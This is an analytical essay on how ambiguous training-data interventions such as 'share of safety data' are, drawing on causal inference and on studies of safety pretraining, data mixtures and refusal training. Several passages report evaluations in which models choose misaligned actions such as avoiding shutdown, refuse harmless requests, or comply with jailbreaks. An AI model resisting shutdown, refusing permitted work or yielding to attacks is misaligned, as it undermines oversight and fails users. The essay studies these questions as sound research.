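Broadbent, Vandenbroucke and Pearce (2016), in their *Authors’ Reply* to VanderWeele and other critics, complain that the approach requiring well-defined interventions never makes clear what an intervention is. In practice, researchers have accepted a looser standard. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology*, a methods guide, allows an exposure to vary between people if the variation doesn't meaningfully change its effect. *Estimating the causal effects of income on health* reports a strong argument that no exposure in epidemiology meets the requirement in its strictest sense. It recommends that researchers judge which variations are a problem and state what their estimates combine. More recently, Eisenberg-Guyot, Kezios and colleagues (2025) study how applied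 epidemiology handles the consistency assumption in *Inconsistent consistency*.

### Pearl's reply applied to training data

Part of Pearl's reply works better for training data than it does for obesity. Exercise affects the heart in ways unrelated to weight, so its effect is hard to separate from the effect of weight. The way a training file is produced, however, affects the model only through the file's contents. If human contractors and a language model wrote the same 1,000 examples, A would return the same model for either file. Pearl imagines "Lady Nature" performing a delicate operation that changes only the fat in a muscle. A researcher can do the equivalent for a training run by swapping one file for another and keeping the order, seed and settings the same. The intervention do(examples = this file) is therefore neutral about means, as Pearl wants.

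Requiring the intervention to be minimal doesn't determine which dataset do(share = 1%) produces. To go from no safety data to 1,000 safety examples out of 100,000, a team must replace 1,000 existing examples, and every choice of 1,000 replacements is an equally small change. If the team has a pool of 100,000 safety examples, the number of possible choices has more than 2,400 digits.

Pearl's account of obesity supports the same conclusion. He grants that body-mass index is only a coarse proxy and that obesity should ideally be represented by a vector, or list, of many factors. He assumes we can model their joint effect. In training, the corresponding list is the list of examples. His argument therefore supports attributing an effect to the examples, while "include 1,000 safety examples" is closer to his instruction about the wall, with a vast number of possible colours.

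*Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* (Dong, 2022) explains why obesity and total cholesterol are different cases. Some interventions, such as exercise to reduce obesity, are "ham-handed", meaning that they also affect the outcome in other ways. The variable of interest may still have a single effect, which researchers may be able to recover by measuring the side effect and subtracting it. According to Dong, Hernán and Taubman's argument does not show that obesity's own effect is ill-defined, since that depends on how fat tissue causes disease. Total cholesterol, however, is a heterogeneous variable, so its effect stays ambiguous even under an ideal intervention.

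The share of safety data resembles total cholesterol in this respect. Holding some of the detail fixed doesn't isolate the effect of the coarse variable either. Dong points out that if X is the sum of X_1 and X_2, then intervening on X while holding X_1 fixed is the same as intervening on X_2. Likewise, a team that holds the number of bare refusals fixed and raises the share of safety data by adding reasoned answers measures the effect of reasoned answers.

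Dong describes another kind of ambiguity, where people disagree about what the variable consists of. The main example is race, which one theory defines by genes, while others include upbringing or ancestry. An ideal intervention on race would therefore change different things under different theories. Disagreement about whether harmless look-alike requests count as safety data is much simpler, and a written definition can resolve it. A definition of "high-quality text" that everyone accepts would be harder to write.

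Pressure avoids these difficulties because nearly all the positions and velocities that a gas's molecules could have produce the same force on the walls, a point Pearl doesn't dwell on. A litre of air contains more than 10^22 molecules, and the force is the sum of a huge number of tiny impacts. There would be an exception if every molecule moved parallel to one wall, because none would hit it, even though the amount of gas, the volume and the total energy could be the same as before. Pumping up a tyre doesn't produce such an arrangement, but people choose their safety examples, and a set made up only of one-line refusals is something like a gas whose molecules all move the same way.

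A summary of training data therefore behaves like pressure only if the details it leaves out hardly affect the outcome for the datasets that people might use. This can happen when the summarized data has no effect on the outcome. If safety examples of every common kind left a model's arithmetic unchanged, a developer could ignore arithmetic when choosing the share of safety data, much as Pearl's researchers could ignore cigarette taxes if smoking were harmless.

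### Effects that depend on the available actions

*Phenomenological Causality* describes a box with dials that display several quantities and knobs that change them. One cautious response is to treat the knobs as the only causes and study what each of them does. For a training run, this would mean making claims only about the examples, order, seed and settings. The paper describes this response as clean but unsatisfying, because it leaves the relations inside the box unexplained. A developer who adopted it would have to give up every rule of thumb about amounts of data, since those amounts are summaries.

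The alternative is to make causal claims relative to a set of actions. Recall the example with four variables, where X_1 causes Y_1, Y_2 causes X_2, and the coarse variables are the two averages. In the simplest case the equations are Y_1 = X_1 and X_2 = Y_2. Suppose someone wants to raise the X average by 1:

| Action | Change in the X average | Change in the Y average |
|---|---|---|
| raise X_1 by 2 | 1 | 1 |
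| raise X_2 by 2 | 1 | 0 |
| raise X_1 by 4 and lower X_2 by 2 | 1 | 2 |

Changing X_1 and X_2 in opposite directions can produce any effect on the Y average, including a negative one. Someone who can change only X_1 will still find that every increase in the X average produces an equal increase in the Y average.

Likewise, two developers who each sample at random from their own safety dataset may find different but equally stable effects of 1% safety data. Each is right about the actions available to them, but the number is misleading if either publishes it without specifying the dataset.

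The direction of influence can vary too. Engineers who change the share of safety data in training see the attack success rate change as a result. Testers who invent a new kind of attack see the opposite effect, because the measured rate rises and engineers respond by adding refusals to the training data. Over a company's successive releases, both processes could contribute to the correlation between the share and the rate.

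The effect of reducing traffic on a road is also undefined until we specify how the traffic is reduced. *Phenomenological Causality* gives the example of a strict speed limit that makes drivers abandon one road, which increases traffic on others. Traffic on the other roads would not increase if the drivers had switched to new buses instead.

### Deciding which actions count

If the effect of setting a coarse variable depends on the action used to set it, we have to decide which actions count as setting it. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* shows how this can go wrong in a dialogue. Sofia believes that A causes B, so she predicts that A will stay the same if Omar sets B to 5. Omar does something that makes B equal to 5, but A changes too. Sofia replies that he must have also intervened on A. He tries again until A stays the same, and she says her prediction was right.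 No experiment could have proved her wrong, because she counts an action as an intervention on B only if the result matches her prediction.

The same thing could easily happen with safety data. Suppose one team claims that 1% safety data halves the attack success rate, and another team tries it and finds no change. If the first team replies that the other team's examples weren't real safety data, and its only test of real safety data is whether the model became safer, then no experiment could refute its claim.

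The paper proves that this circularity is hard to avoid. It lists requirements that look reasonable for any rule linking actions to interventions. An action should count as an intervention if it has exactly the results that the model predicts for that intervention. One action shouldn't count as two interventions with different predicted results. Whether an action counts shouldn't depend on which other interventions the model includes, and no action that creates new statistical dependencies should count. For any action that has an effect, a rule that meets all of these requirements is equivalent to Sofia's, so researchers have to relax at least one of them to avoid the circularity.

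Experiments can refute a coarse model if a rule is fixed in advance. In one version of the cholesterol example, heart disease is measured by a numerical score. The coarse model, fitted to observational data, predicts that raising average total cholesterol by one unit will raise the average score by 0.5. But an action that raises LDL by one unit raises the score by 2. An experimenter who has never heard of LDL can still see that the prediction failed. Similarly, a developer could discover that "1% safety data" is ambiguous without knowing which feature of the examples is responsible.

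The paper considers one rule that counts only the simplest way of carrying out an intervention, and illustrates it with a figure that can stand in six positions. Positions 1 to 3 are on the left and 4 to 6 on the right. Odd-numbered positions bring a reward and even-numbered ones a penalty. If the figure usually picks a position at random, going left brings a reward two times out of three. A model with these odds correctly predicts what happens when someone sends the figure left if the simplest action is to choose at random among the positions on the left. The prediction is wrong if the simplest action is the shortest walk, because the figure then always goes to position 2 and gets the penalty.

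A company could choose safety data by drawing at random from a large pool or by taking whatever refusal file is already on its server. Both methods are simple, but the second takes less effort, so a busy team is likely to prefer it. The rule "use the simplest method" therefore isn't precise enough unless it says what simplicity means.

Developers who want a more honest language model might train it on human ratings of its answers, or use constitutional AI, in which written principles guide the training. According to the paper, people have no shared intuition about whether these are the same intervention on honesty. Honesty is a property of the trained model, so this ambiguity arises one step later than it does for the share of safety data. The paper adds that language models increasingly propose experiments for human scientists to run, and that there is less reason to expect the models and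 the scientists to share unstated conventions about what to hold fixed. An instruction such as "rerun this with 2% safety data" would need to name the file.

### Token count from a fixed distribution

Of the common summaries of training data, the number of tokens probably comes closest to behaving like pressure, as long as the tokens come from a fixed distribution. In practice, this means the developer draws documents at random from one large collection until the total reaches the target. Two draws of the same size contain different documents, so the same token count can be realized in many ways, but random sampling makes most of these realizations alike.

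Suppose that 1% of the documents in the collection are about chemistry. In a random draw of n documents, the share about chemistry has a standard deviation of

√(0.01 × 0.99 / n).

With a million documents, the standard deviation of the chemistry share is about 0.01 percentage points, so 95% of draws will contain between 0.98% and 1.02% chemistry. The same holds for any other topic or style that is about as common. The draws therefore contain different texts but have nearly the same composition.

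Scaling laws fit this picture. Researchers train models of many sizes on varying amounts of data, and fit a curve that predicts the loss, which is the average error in predicting the next token. A common form is

L = E + a/N^α + b/D^β,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and the fit determines the other constants. If β were 0.3, for example, doubling the token count would reduce the last term by about 19%. The formula contains nothing about which documents supplied the tokens. If different random draws of the same size led to very different losses, the points would scatter widely and no such curve could fit them well. A good fit is therefore indirect evidence that, for the loss, the choice of documents within one collection matters little. Training several models on separate draws of the same size would test this directly.

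The evidence doesn't extend to tokens from a different collection, for which the constants may differ. MixtureVitae compares pretraining datasets at an equal token budget, which would be pointless if the token count alone determined the result. Dong describes a similar limit for biodiversity. More diverse ecosystems tend to be more stable, but two equally diverse habitats can differ in stability because their species interact differently. Dong thinks one may still treat diversity as a well-defined cause among habitats with similar interactions.

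Even within one collection, a token count can be ambiguous. Different programs split text into tokens differently, so 300 billion tokens may represent different amounts of text. Models trained on the same number of tokens can also differ because of the learning-rate schedule. A developer might plan a run of 200 billion tokens and stop it halfway, while the learning rate is still high, or plan a run of 100 billion and let the rate fall as intended. Both models are trained on 100 billion tokens, possibly the same ones, but their losses will generally differ. Nor can a developer add tokens to a run without also changing the number of updates, the batch size or the number of passes through the data.

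Averaging also works less well for outcomes that depend on rare documents. If one document in a million mentions a particular village, about 37% of random draws of a million documents will not mention it. Two models trained on different draws could then have almost identical losses even if only one of them can output the village's location.

Small samples make this problem much more common. In a random draw of 1,000 safety examples, a type of disguised request that makes up 1% of the pool will usually appear between 4 and 16 times. Knowing the size of the safety set and its share of the training data isn't enough to tell whether a model learns to resist such requests as well from 4 examples as from 16.

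## Changing an amount by adding, replacing, repeating or moving examples

Drawing safety examples at random from one fixed pool largely settles what they contain, but "raise the safety share from 0 to 10%" can still describe more than one intervention. Suppose a team has 10,000 task examples, such as solved mathematics problems, and plans to go through the training set once, with 8 examples per update.

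A team with 10,000 task examples could make safety data 10% of its training set in several ways. It could keep every task example and add 1,111 safety examples, for a total of 11,111. It could replace 1,000 task examples with 1,000 safety examples. If good safety examples are scarce, it could fill those 1,000 places with 100 safety examples, each repeated ten times.

| | Add | Replace | Replace and repeat |
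|---|---|---|---|
| Examples processed | 11,111 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Weight updates | 1,389 | 1,250 | 1,250 |
| Distinct safety examples | 1,111 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Task examples lost | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Adding examples gives the model 11% more training, so a change in its behaviour could come partly from the extra updates. Replacing examples keeps the run the same length, but the team has to choose which task examples to remove. Removing a random tenth of the problems hardly changes the mix of topics, while removing 1,000 geometry problems might leave the model much worse at geometry.

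The gap between adding and replacing grows with the target. To reach a share p by adding to T task examples, the team needs

s = pT / (1 − p)

safety examples. For a share of 1% that is 101, and it makes little difference whether the team adds 101 examples or swaps in 100. For a share of 50% it is 10,000, which doubles the length of the run, whereas replacing would halve the task data.

The safety share also depends on what the team counts. If refusals average 100 tokens and task examples average 400, swapping in 1,000 refusals makes safety data 10% of the examples but only 2.7% of the tokens. The team would need to swap in about 3,077 refusals to reach 10% of the tokens. If it counts each distinct text once, the run that repeats 100 examples has a safety share of 1.1%.

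### Adding versus substituting

Nutrition researchers have the same difficulty with diets, because the calories from fat, protein and carbohydrate add up to a person's total energy intake. In *A causal inference perspective on the analysis of compositional data*, Arnold, Berrie and colleagues (2020) distinguish two effects of fat on body weight. The total effect is the effect of adding fat to the diet while eating everything else as before. The relative effect is the effect of eating more fat and less of other things, so that total energy intake stays the same.

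Adding safety examples can affect a model's mathematics score differently from swapping them in for mathematics problems. Suppose the score is aX + bY plus a constant, where X is the number of safety examples and Y is the number of mathematics problems. Adding one safety example changes the score by a, while replacing a mathematics problem with one changes it by a − b. If safety examples have no effect on mathematics, a is zero. A team that adds them will then correctly find no change in the score, and a team that swaps them in will correctly find that each swap lowers the score by b.

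When a total is fixed, one part can grow only if another shrinks. A day has 24 hours, so nobody can sit for longer without spending less time on something else, and Arnold and colleagues conclude that sitting has only a relative effect. The same is true of the amount of safety data in a training run with a fixed number of examples, and of its share in any run, because shares sum to one. Raising the safety share to 10% lowers the combined share of everything else to 90%, even if the team deletes nothing.

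With three or more components, the relative effect of increasing one also depends on which others it replaces. Tomova, Gilthorpe and Tennant (2022), in *Theory and performance of substitution models for estimating relative causal effects*, simulated diets of seven nutrients, each with its own effect on blood glucose. In the simulation, 100 kilocalories of sugar raised glucose by 3.20 mg/dL more than 100 kilocalories of protein did. The difference was 2.50 mg/dL when sugar replaced a mixture of protein, fat and fibre, and 1.75 mg/dL when it replaced a mixture of everything else. They conclude that sugar has no single relative effect.

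They found that the unit can even change the sign. These are the effects of meat on glucose in the same simulation:

| Meat replaces | Per 100 kcal | Per 100 g |
|---|---|---|
| fish | +0.16 | +5.15 |
| cereal, dairy, fish, nuts and miscellaneous foods | −0.65 | +1.44 |
| all other foods | −0.78 | +6.48 |

Training examples differ in length, so swapping them one for one usually also changes how much text the model trains on. With the lengths above, replacing 1,000 task examples with refusals cuts the amount of text by 7.5%.

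Measuring safety data as a share of the total doesn't remove the ambiguity. *Adjustment for energy intake in nutritional research* compares four common ways of accounting for total energy, and describes one of them, expressing a nutrient as a proportion of the total, as having "an obscure interpretation". The share of safety examples in a training set is the same kind of proportion. A team with 100 safety examples and 9,900 task examples can raise the share from 1% to 10% by deleting 9,000 task examples, without adding any safety examples. *Instrumental variable estimation for compositional treatments* gives a related warning about research on gut bacteria, where researchers often summarise the mix of species in a diversity index and then treat the index as a cause.

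It is more useful to include the replacement in the definition of the intervention. *Identification and Estimation of the Average Causal Effects Under Dietary Substitution Strategies* (Chiu and Wen, 2025) studies interventions that replace a food a person would otherwise have eaten with a healthier one, such as chicken in place of processed red meat. The equivalent for training data would be "replace 1,000 task examples, drawn at random, with 1,000 examples drawn at random from this safety file", which is longer than "10% safety data" but specific enough that another team could carry it out.

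Even careful experiments can compare an addition with a replacement. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights and asked them to choose between a well-behaved and a misaligned action, such as avoiding shutdown, in thousands of scenarios. On one set of questions, a model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Filtering out most discussion of AI reduced this to 31%. Keeping that discussion and including synthetic documents about AI systems that behave well reduced it to 9%.

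Tice and colleagues conclude that including good examples works far better than removing bad ones. But they added the synthetic documents to the original 500 billion tokens, which made pretraining 1% longer. For the filtered model, they kept the total at 500 billion by repeating some of the remaining documents, so only 453.5 billion tokens were unique. The extra 1% of training is unlikely to explain a drop from 45% to 9%, but it is harder to say how the filtered model would have done if new documents had replaced the removed ones.

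### Repeating examples

After a model has seen an example several times, it usually predicts the text well, so the slope of its error is small and another pass teaches it little new. Further passes can still make it memorise the wording, as in the privacy studies that König and colleagues criticise. A model trained for ten passes on 100 refusals might therefore recognise those 100 requests very well but handle other harmful requests less well than a model trained on 1,000 different refusals.

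Repetition also makes the choice of examples matter more. Suppose half of the pool is bare refusals and half is reasoned answers. In a random draw of 1,000, the share of bare refusals will be between 47% and 53% about 95% of the time. In a draw of 100, the range is 40% to 60%, and showing each example ten times doesn't narrow it. The smaller draw is also more likely to miss rare types of request. Two teams that follow the same selection rule can therefore end up with noticeably different safety data, even though both count 1,000 safety examples.

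A configuration file can hide how often examples repeat, because the same sampling probability can produce different amounts of repetition. If the program draws from the safety file with a probability of 0.1, then in 10,000 draws it will show each safety example about ten times if the file contains 100 examples, but will rarely show one twice if the file contains 100,000.

It also isn't always clear what counts as a repeat. Tice and colleagues generated their synthetic documents from 2,671 test questions, with about 2,800 documents showing good behaviour for each question. The documents include news articles, lectures and stories, but those written for the same question describe much the same situation. One could count them as millions of distinct examples or as a few thousand heavily repeated ones.

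To see whether the models had learned only those situations, Tice and colleagues held back 1,503 further questions and generated no documents for them. The documents about good behaviour also reduced misaligned choices on these questions, from 40% to 6%. Documents about misbehaving AI systems raised the misaligned rate from 45% to 51% on the questions they were based on, but left it at 40% on the held-back questions. Each situation was repeated in many forms, but the experiment didn't vary the number of forms, so it doesn't measure the effect of repetition itself.

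### Data-mixture scaling laws

Developers of large models choose the proportions of web text, code, books and other sources, mostly by trial and error. Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, try to predict the result instead. They write h_i for the probability of drawing the next sample from source i, so the h's sum to one, and they extend the scaling law for model size N and token count D with a term for the mixture. In the simpler of their two main versions, the loss on some target text is

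L = E + 1 / (C_1 h_1^γ_1 + … + C_k h_k^γ_k) + A/N^α + B/D^β.

The C's and γ's are constants that they fit to experiments. A large C_i means that source i is especially useful for the target.

This formula makes the substitution problem easy to calculate. Take three sources and suppose that the target is code. To keep the arithmetic simple, let every γ be 1, let C be 4 for code and let it be 1 for web text and for books. Now raise the share of books from 20% to 30%:

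| | Web | Code | Books | Mixture term of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting mixture | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.526 |
| Books replace web text | 40% | 30% | 30% | 0.526 |
| Books replace code | 50% | 20% | 30% | 0.625 |
| Books replace both in proportion | 43.75% | 26.25% | 30% | 0.559 |

Raising the share of books by 10 percentage points can have no effect on the loss, a moderate effect or a large one, depending on which other shares are reduced. The formula avoids this ambiguity because it requires every share to be specified.

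Given that list, the law predicts loss well. Shukor and colleagues fitted it to language models with up to 1.4 billion weights, then predicted the losses of models with 3 and 7 billion weights. The simpler law's average error ranged from 0.31% on general web text to 4.45% on Wikipedia. A complete set of proportions over named datasets is therefore close to a well-defined training variable when the outcome is loss. Shukor and colleagues say that earlier mixture laws held model size and token count fixed.

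The best mixture still depends on the outcome measured. Shukor and colleagues trained four models with 7 billion weights on 150 billion tokens each and varied only the proportions. On MMLU, a test of undergraduate-level subjects, the model trained on the dataset's standard proportions scored 25% and the one trained on the best mixture scored 37%. On a test of everyday physical reasoning, all four models scored 78% or 79%. The best mixture can also depend on scale. In the more complex of the two laws, the value of each source can change with model size and token count. For models trained on both text and images, this law predicts that larger models should get more text.

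Applying these laws to a safety share that rises from 0 to 10% would be risky. Shukor and colleagues fitted them to mixtures in which every source had a share of at least about 10%, so a share near zero lies outside their data. The laws predict loss, and a model's loss on harmful requests isn't the same measure as its attack success rate. The laws also assume that the proportions stay the same throughout training and that each source has an endless supply of fresh text. Shukor and colleagues call the second assumption unrealistic for scarce, high-quality data, and safety data is usually scarce.

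### The same material at different stages

Moving examples changes their order but not their number or content. Suppose the team has replaced 1,000 task examples with 1,000 different safety examples, and that the learning rate falls in a straight line to zero over the run. If we add up the learning rates of all the updates, safety data accounts for 10% of the total when the safety examples are spread evenly, 19% when they all come first and 1% when they all come last. But examples at the end have an advantage too, because no later training can overwrite what the model learned from them. We therefore can't tell from these percentages which order makes the model safer.

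In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied when safety data was introduced in pretraining, using models with 1.7 billion weights trained on 600 billion tokens. The safety data consisted of harmful web pages rewritten with context about the dangers, conversations in which an assistant refuses, and moral lessons. In one version, they also inserted a special tag into harmful text. They introduced this material from the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never, and trained on text free of harmful content until then.

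The best starting point depended on the test and on how the model generated its answers. Sam and colleagues compared ordinary sampling with SafeBeam, a search method that considers several continuations at once and drops those most likely to lead to the harmfulness tag.

| Test | Best start with ordinary sampling | Best start with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| after pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| after instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
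| after further training on mathematics | about 20% | 0% |
| attack strings optimised against each model | little difference | 20% or 60% |

They hypothesize that a model may absorb safety lessons more deeply once it has a general grasp of language, and that SafeBeam, by contrast, relies on a strong association between the tag and harmful text, which takes longer to build.

An earlier start also means more safety material, as Sam and colleagues acknowledge. The models had 600, 480, 240 or 0 billion tokens of training left when the material was introduced. They argue that timing must matter beyond quantity because the results don't rise steadily with the amount. But quantity alone could produce the same pattern if safety material helps only up to some amount and does harm beyond it. Their trivia results do look like an effect of quantity. Accuracy was 12.7% for the earliest start, 10.0% for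 the next, and about 6% for the other two, perhaps because the rewritten pages contain facts that the filtered text lacks. Their error bands for attack success also seem to reflect random sampling of answers and not repeated pretraining, since the results for SafeBeam, which involves no random sampling, have no error bands.

Tice and colleagues come closer to moving a fixed block of text. They inserted the same 500 million tokens of synthetic documents either during midtraining, a stage of 50 billion higher-quality tokens after the main pretraining, or in a final stage of 1 billion tokens. In both cases the documents made up about 0.09% of the model's training text. But moving them also changed their concentration within the stage, from 1% of the midtraining text to half of the final billion tokens.

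Later insertion had the larger effect on the base models. After further training to follow instructions and behave safely, the pattern was less clear. Models with synthetic documents throughout pretraining and midtraining chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time, against 15.2% for those that got them only in the final stage. Including them throughout took about eleven times as many synthetic tokens. Tice and colleagues did not repeat their runs with other seeds, so a gap of two percentage points could be noise, but its small size suggests that a late, concentrated dose can have most of the effect of a much larger one.

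The documents about misbehaving AI systems gave a stranger result. When Tice and colleagues spread them throughout pretraining, the model was less misaligned after safety training than a model that had never seen them. But inserting them late could increase misalignment, and that increase survived safety training. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target. The amounts differed here as well, but a reversal in the effect is a stronger warning than a change in its size. Adding documents about misaligned AI has no single effect on the finished model, even when the documents all come from one source.

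The remaining option is to wait until fine-tuning. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) created the safety material that Sam and colleagues later used. In *Safety Pretraining*, they compared inserting harmfulness tags during pretraining with inserting them only during fine-tuning. They then trained both models on ordinary mathematics problems, which often weakens safety training by accident. Afterwards, attacks succeeded about 8% of the time against the model with tags in pretraining and about 30% of the time against the model with tags only in fine-tuning.

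They take this as evidence that safety has to be introduced early. But the comparison changes more than the training stage. Pretraining involves far more text than fine-tuning, so the first model saw many more tags. According to their description, models with tags in pretraining also got some tagged examples in fine-tuning, so the tags in pretraining were added rather than moved from fine-tuning. The score of about 8% also comes from their complete recipe, which includes rewritten pages, refusals and moral lessons that may account for part of the gap.

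The measured effect also depends on when the models are tested. Maini and colleagues found that, right after safety fine-tuning, all their main models had attack success rates near zero, whether or not their pretraining had included safety material. The rates differed only after the mathematics training. A developer who tested before that step would conclude that safety data in pretraining made no difference, which might be nearly true of a model that gets no further training.

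## More safety data: which examples and which responses

A team that has decided how much safety data to use, when to introduce it and what it replaces must still choose the requests and write the responses. Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, mixed safety examples into ordinary fine-tuning data. *DataRx* credits them with showing that a small number of such examples can limit the loss of safety that fine-tuning often causes. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) cites them for the drawback that the resulting models may reject harmless requests, often with a generic refusal.

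Several experiments from 2026 keep the number of safety examples fixed and change something else. They cast doubt on the view that only the amount of safety data matters, with too little leaving a model unsafe and too much making it refuse anything that sounds dangerous. The researchers don't use the term "ambiguous manipulation", but each experiment in effect compares several ways of providing the same amount of safety data.

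### Response form

Kim and Kim combined 256 safety examples from Bianchi and colleagues' dataset with 1,024 general examples from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers, so safety data made up 20% of every training set. They fine-tuned four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen families. They started from the base versions so that earlier instruction training wouldn't affect the results. For each model, they changed only the responses to the 256 safety requests between runs.

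Most responses in the original dataset begin with a stock refusal, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", followed by a rationale explaining what is wrong with the request. Kim and Kim had a larger language model rewrite the responses to contain only the refusal, only the rationale, or both, with the refusal at the beginning, in the middle or at the end. They also made two variants of the rationale, one that names the requested action, as in "counterfeiting money is illegal", and one that mentions only "this kind of behavior".

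The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B. AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct contain direct harmful requests, so low figures are better. The XSTest prompts here are harmless but resemble harmful ones, so high figures are better.

| Form of the 256 responses | Complied with AdvBench | Complied with MaliciousInstruct | Complied with harmless XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| refusal, then rationale | 2% | 2% | 39% |
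| refusal only | 3% | 2% | 48% |
| refusal in the middle of the rationale | 3% | 3% | 58% |
| refusal after the rationale | 2% | 4% | 60% |
| rationale that avoids naming the action | 3% | 2% | 66% |
| rationale only | 2% | 6% | 71% |
| rationale that names the action | 4% | 5% | 80% |

Moving the refusal from the beginning of the training responses to the end leaves their wording almost unchanged, yet it raised compliance with harmless prompts from 39% to 60%. Removing the refusal raised compliance to 71%. When asked how to blow up a balloon, the model trained on refusals followed by rationales declined and advised caution with balloons, while the model trained only on rationales gave instructions.

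All seven forms fit the description "256 safety examples", and also "20% safety data". The choice of form barely affects compliance on AdvBench, which stays between 2% and 4%, but results on XSTest vary by 41 percentage points. A developer who tested only on AdvBench would conclude that the form of the responses doesn't matter. Researchers in the second cholesterol example would make a similar mistake if they measured only heart disease.

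Some of the agreement on AdvBench may come from the test being too easy, because a rate that is already near zero can't fall much further. Kim and Kim therefore also used four harder tests, which include disguised requests and known jailbreaks. These are the average rates of harmful compliance:

| Model | Refusal only | Refusal, then rationale | Rationale only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 21% | 20% |
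| Mistral-7B | 27% | 16% | 15% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16% | 14% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15% | 16% | 15% |

The two forms that include a rationale stayed within one percentage point of each other on every model, at rates well above zero. This is better evidence of a determinate effect than the AdvBench scores. Bare refusals did worse on Llama and Mistral. On WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised requests, Mistral complied 33% of the time after training on bare refusals and 16% after either of the other forms. The invented team that answered every harmful request with the same one-line refusal also ended up with a model that complied with disguised requests.

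Dropping the refusal helped on several models. Compliance with harmless XSTest prompts rose from 49% to 75% on Mistral, from 44% to 68% on Gemma and from 37% to 65% on Qwen, and rationales that named the action raised it further on all three. Kim and Kim also found a large gain on models with 2, 3, 70 and 72 billion weights. They don't report repeated runs with different seeds, but seed noise is unlikely to explain large differences in the same direction on eight models.

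Other comparisons between forms were less stable. Adding a rationale after a bare refusal lowered harmless compliance from 48% to 39% on Llama-3.1-8B, but raised it from 38% to 50% on the 70B version. A developer who chose between the two forms by testing the small model would have picked the worse one for the large model.

### Why a stock refusal matters

Length is one possible explanation. The bare refusals averaged 89 characters and the rationales 361. Kim and Kim cut each rationale to its first sentence, which brought the average down to 98 characters, and trained all four models again. The models still complied with 69% to 74% of the harmless XSTest prompts, about as many as with the full rationales.

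Kim and Kim think that a fixed opening teaches the model a shortcut. If every response to a request with words like "kill" or "shoot" begins the same way, the model can learn to produce that opening whenever those words appear, without working out what the person wants. In one of their tests, putting "Thank you for asking!" before every rationale lowered Llama's compliance with harmless requests from 71% to 44%, even though the phrase is not a refusal. In another, replacing the single stock refusal with 15 different wordings raised Llama's compliance from 39% to 55% but left Gemma's at 44%, so varying the wording does not reliably help.

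They also trained five versions in which only about 51 of the 256 responses began with a refusal. These were the responses to requests containing one chosen word. When the word was "shoot", Llama's compliance with harmless requests containing "shoot" fell from 88% to 72%, while its compliance with those containing "kill" or "drug" hardly changed. Kim and Kim describe the effect as specific to the chosen word, but their figures for "money" fit that description less well, because compliance with harmless requests about money fell from 60% to 42% even when the refusals accompanied a different word. Each figure is based on only 50 prompts, so some of the changes could be due to chance.

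Llama's general ability, averaged over six standard benchmarks, hardly depended on the response form, with scores between 53% and 54%. But on a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen solved 82% after training on bare refusals and 69% after training on rationales, while Gemma solved 58% and 65% respectively. Kim and Kim call the differences negligible. That seems fair for the averages, but it would take repeated runs to tell whether the mathematics gaps of 13 and 7 points, which are in opposite directions, are noise.

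### Amount and form together

The dosage view predicts that more safety data will produce more false refusals. Kim and Kim repeated their main comparison with 512, 1,024 and 2,048 safety examples. The following table shows how harmless compliance on XSTest changed between 256 and 2,048 examples:

| Model | Refusal only | Refusal, then rationale | Rationale only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% → 16% | 39% → 35% | 71% → 70% |
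| Mistral-7B | 56% → 41% | 49% → 43% | 75% → 68% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 50% → 40% | 44% → 42% | 68% → 60% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31% → 20% | 37% → 34% | 65% → 54% |

The prediction is right about the direction in all twelve cases, but the size of the effect depends on the form of the responses. For Llama, using eight times as many examples cut compliance with harmless prompts by two-thirds when the responses were bare refusals, but barely changed it when they were rationales. The form made a large difference at every amount of safety data. With 2,048 examples, Llama complied with 16% of the harmless prompts after training on bare refusals and 70% after training on rationales.

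The intermediate sizes also show that adding safety data doesn't always have a steady effect. After training on rationales alone, Gemma complied with 3% of the harmful MaliciousInstruct requests at 256 examples, 11% at 512, 7% at 1,024 and 4% at 2,048. Mistral's rate followed a similar pattern, rising from 6% to 12% and then falling to 4%. A team that compared only 256 with 512 examples would have concluded that more safety data made both models less safe.

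These experiments appear to add safety data to the same 1,024 general examples without replacing any of them. If so, the share of safety data rose from 20% to 67%, and the number of weight updates grew by a factor of 2.4.

### Choice of requests

In one experiment, *DataRx* reverses Kim and Kim's design by varying the requests and keeping the responses identical. The researchers gave a model harmful requests from Aegis, a public safety dataset, and classed those it already refused as "easy" and those it answered unsafely as "hard". They then paired every request with the same one-sentence refusal and fine-tuned on either the easy or the hard group. On all three models they tried, training on the hard requests led to a lower attack success rate.

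Their explanation is that a refusal teaches the model little if the model would have refused anyway. The easy and hard groups are a crude division, so the paper replaces them with a score. A language model passes text through a series of layers, and each layer represents the text as a long list of numbers. The researchers run 100 harmful requests with refusals and 100 with compliant answers through the model, and average the lists at each layer. This gives a refusal centre r and a compliance centre c for that layer. For any request with an answer, let h be its list at the same layer. The layer's refusal score is

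s = cos(h, r) − cos(h, c),

where cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Averaging s over all layers gives an overall refusal score R. The value of a candidate safety example is then

R(request with the dataset's answer) − R(request with the model's own answer).

A high value means that the dataset's answer looks much more like a refusal than the model's own answer does. For a question about how to deface Mount Rushmore, the dataset's answer is a refusal and scores 0.14, while the model's own answer scores −0.10, so the example's value is 0.24. For a question about robbing the Louvre, both answers are refusals, and the value is −0.02. The method considers only harmful requests that the dataset answers with a refusal, and selects those with the highest values.

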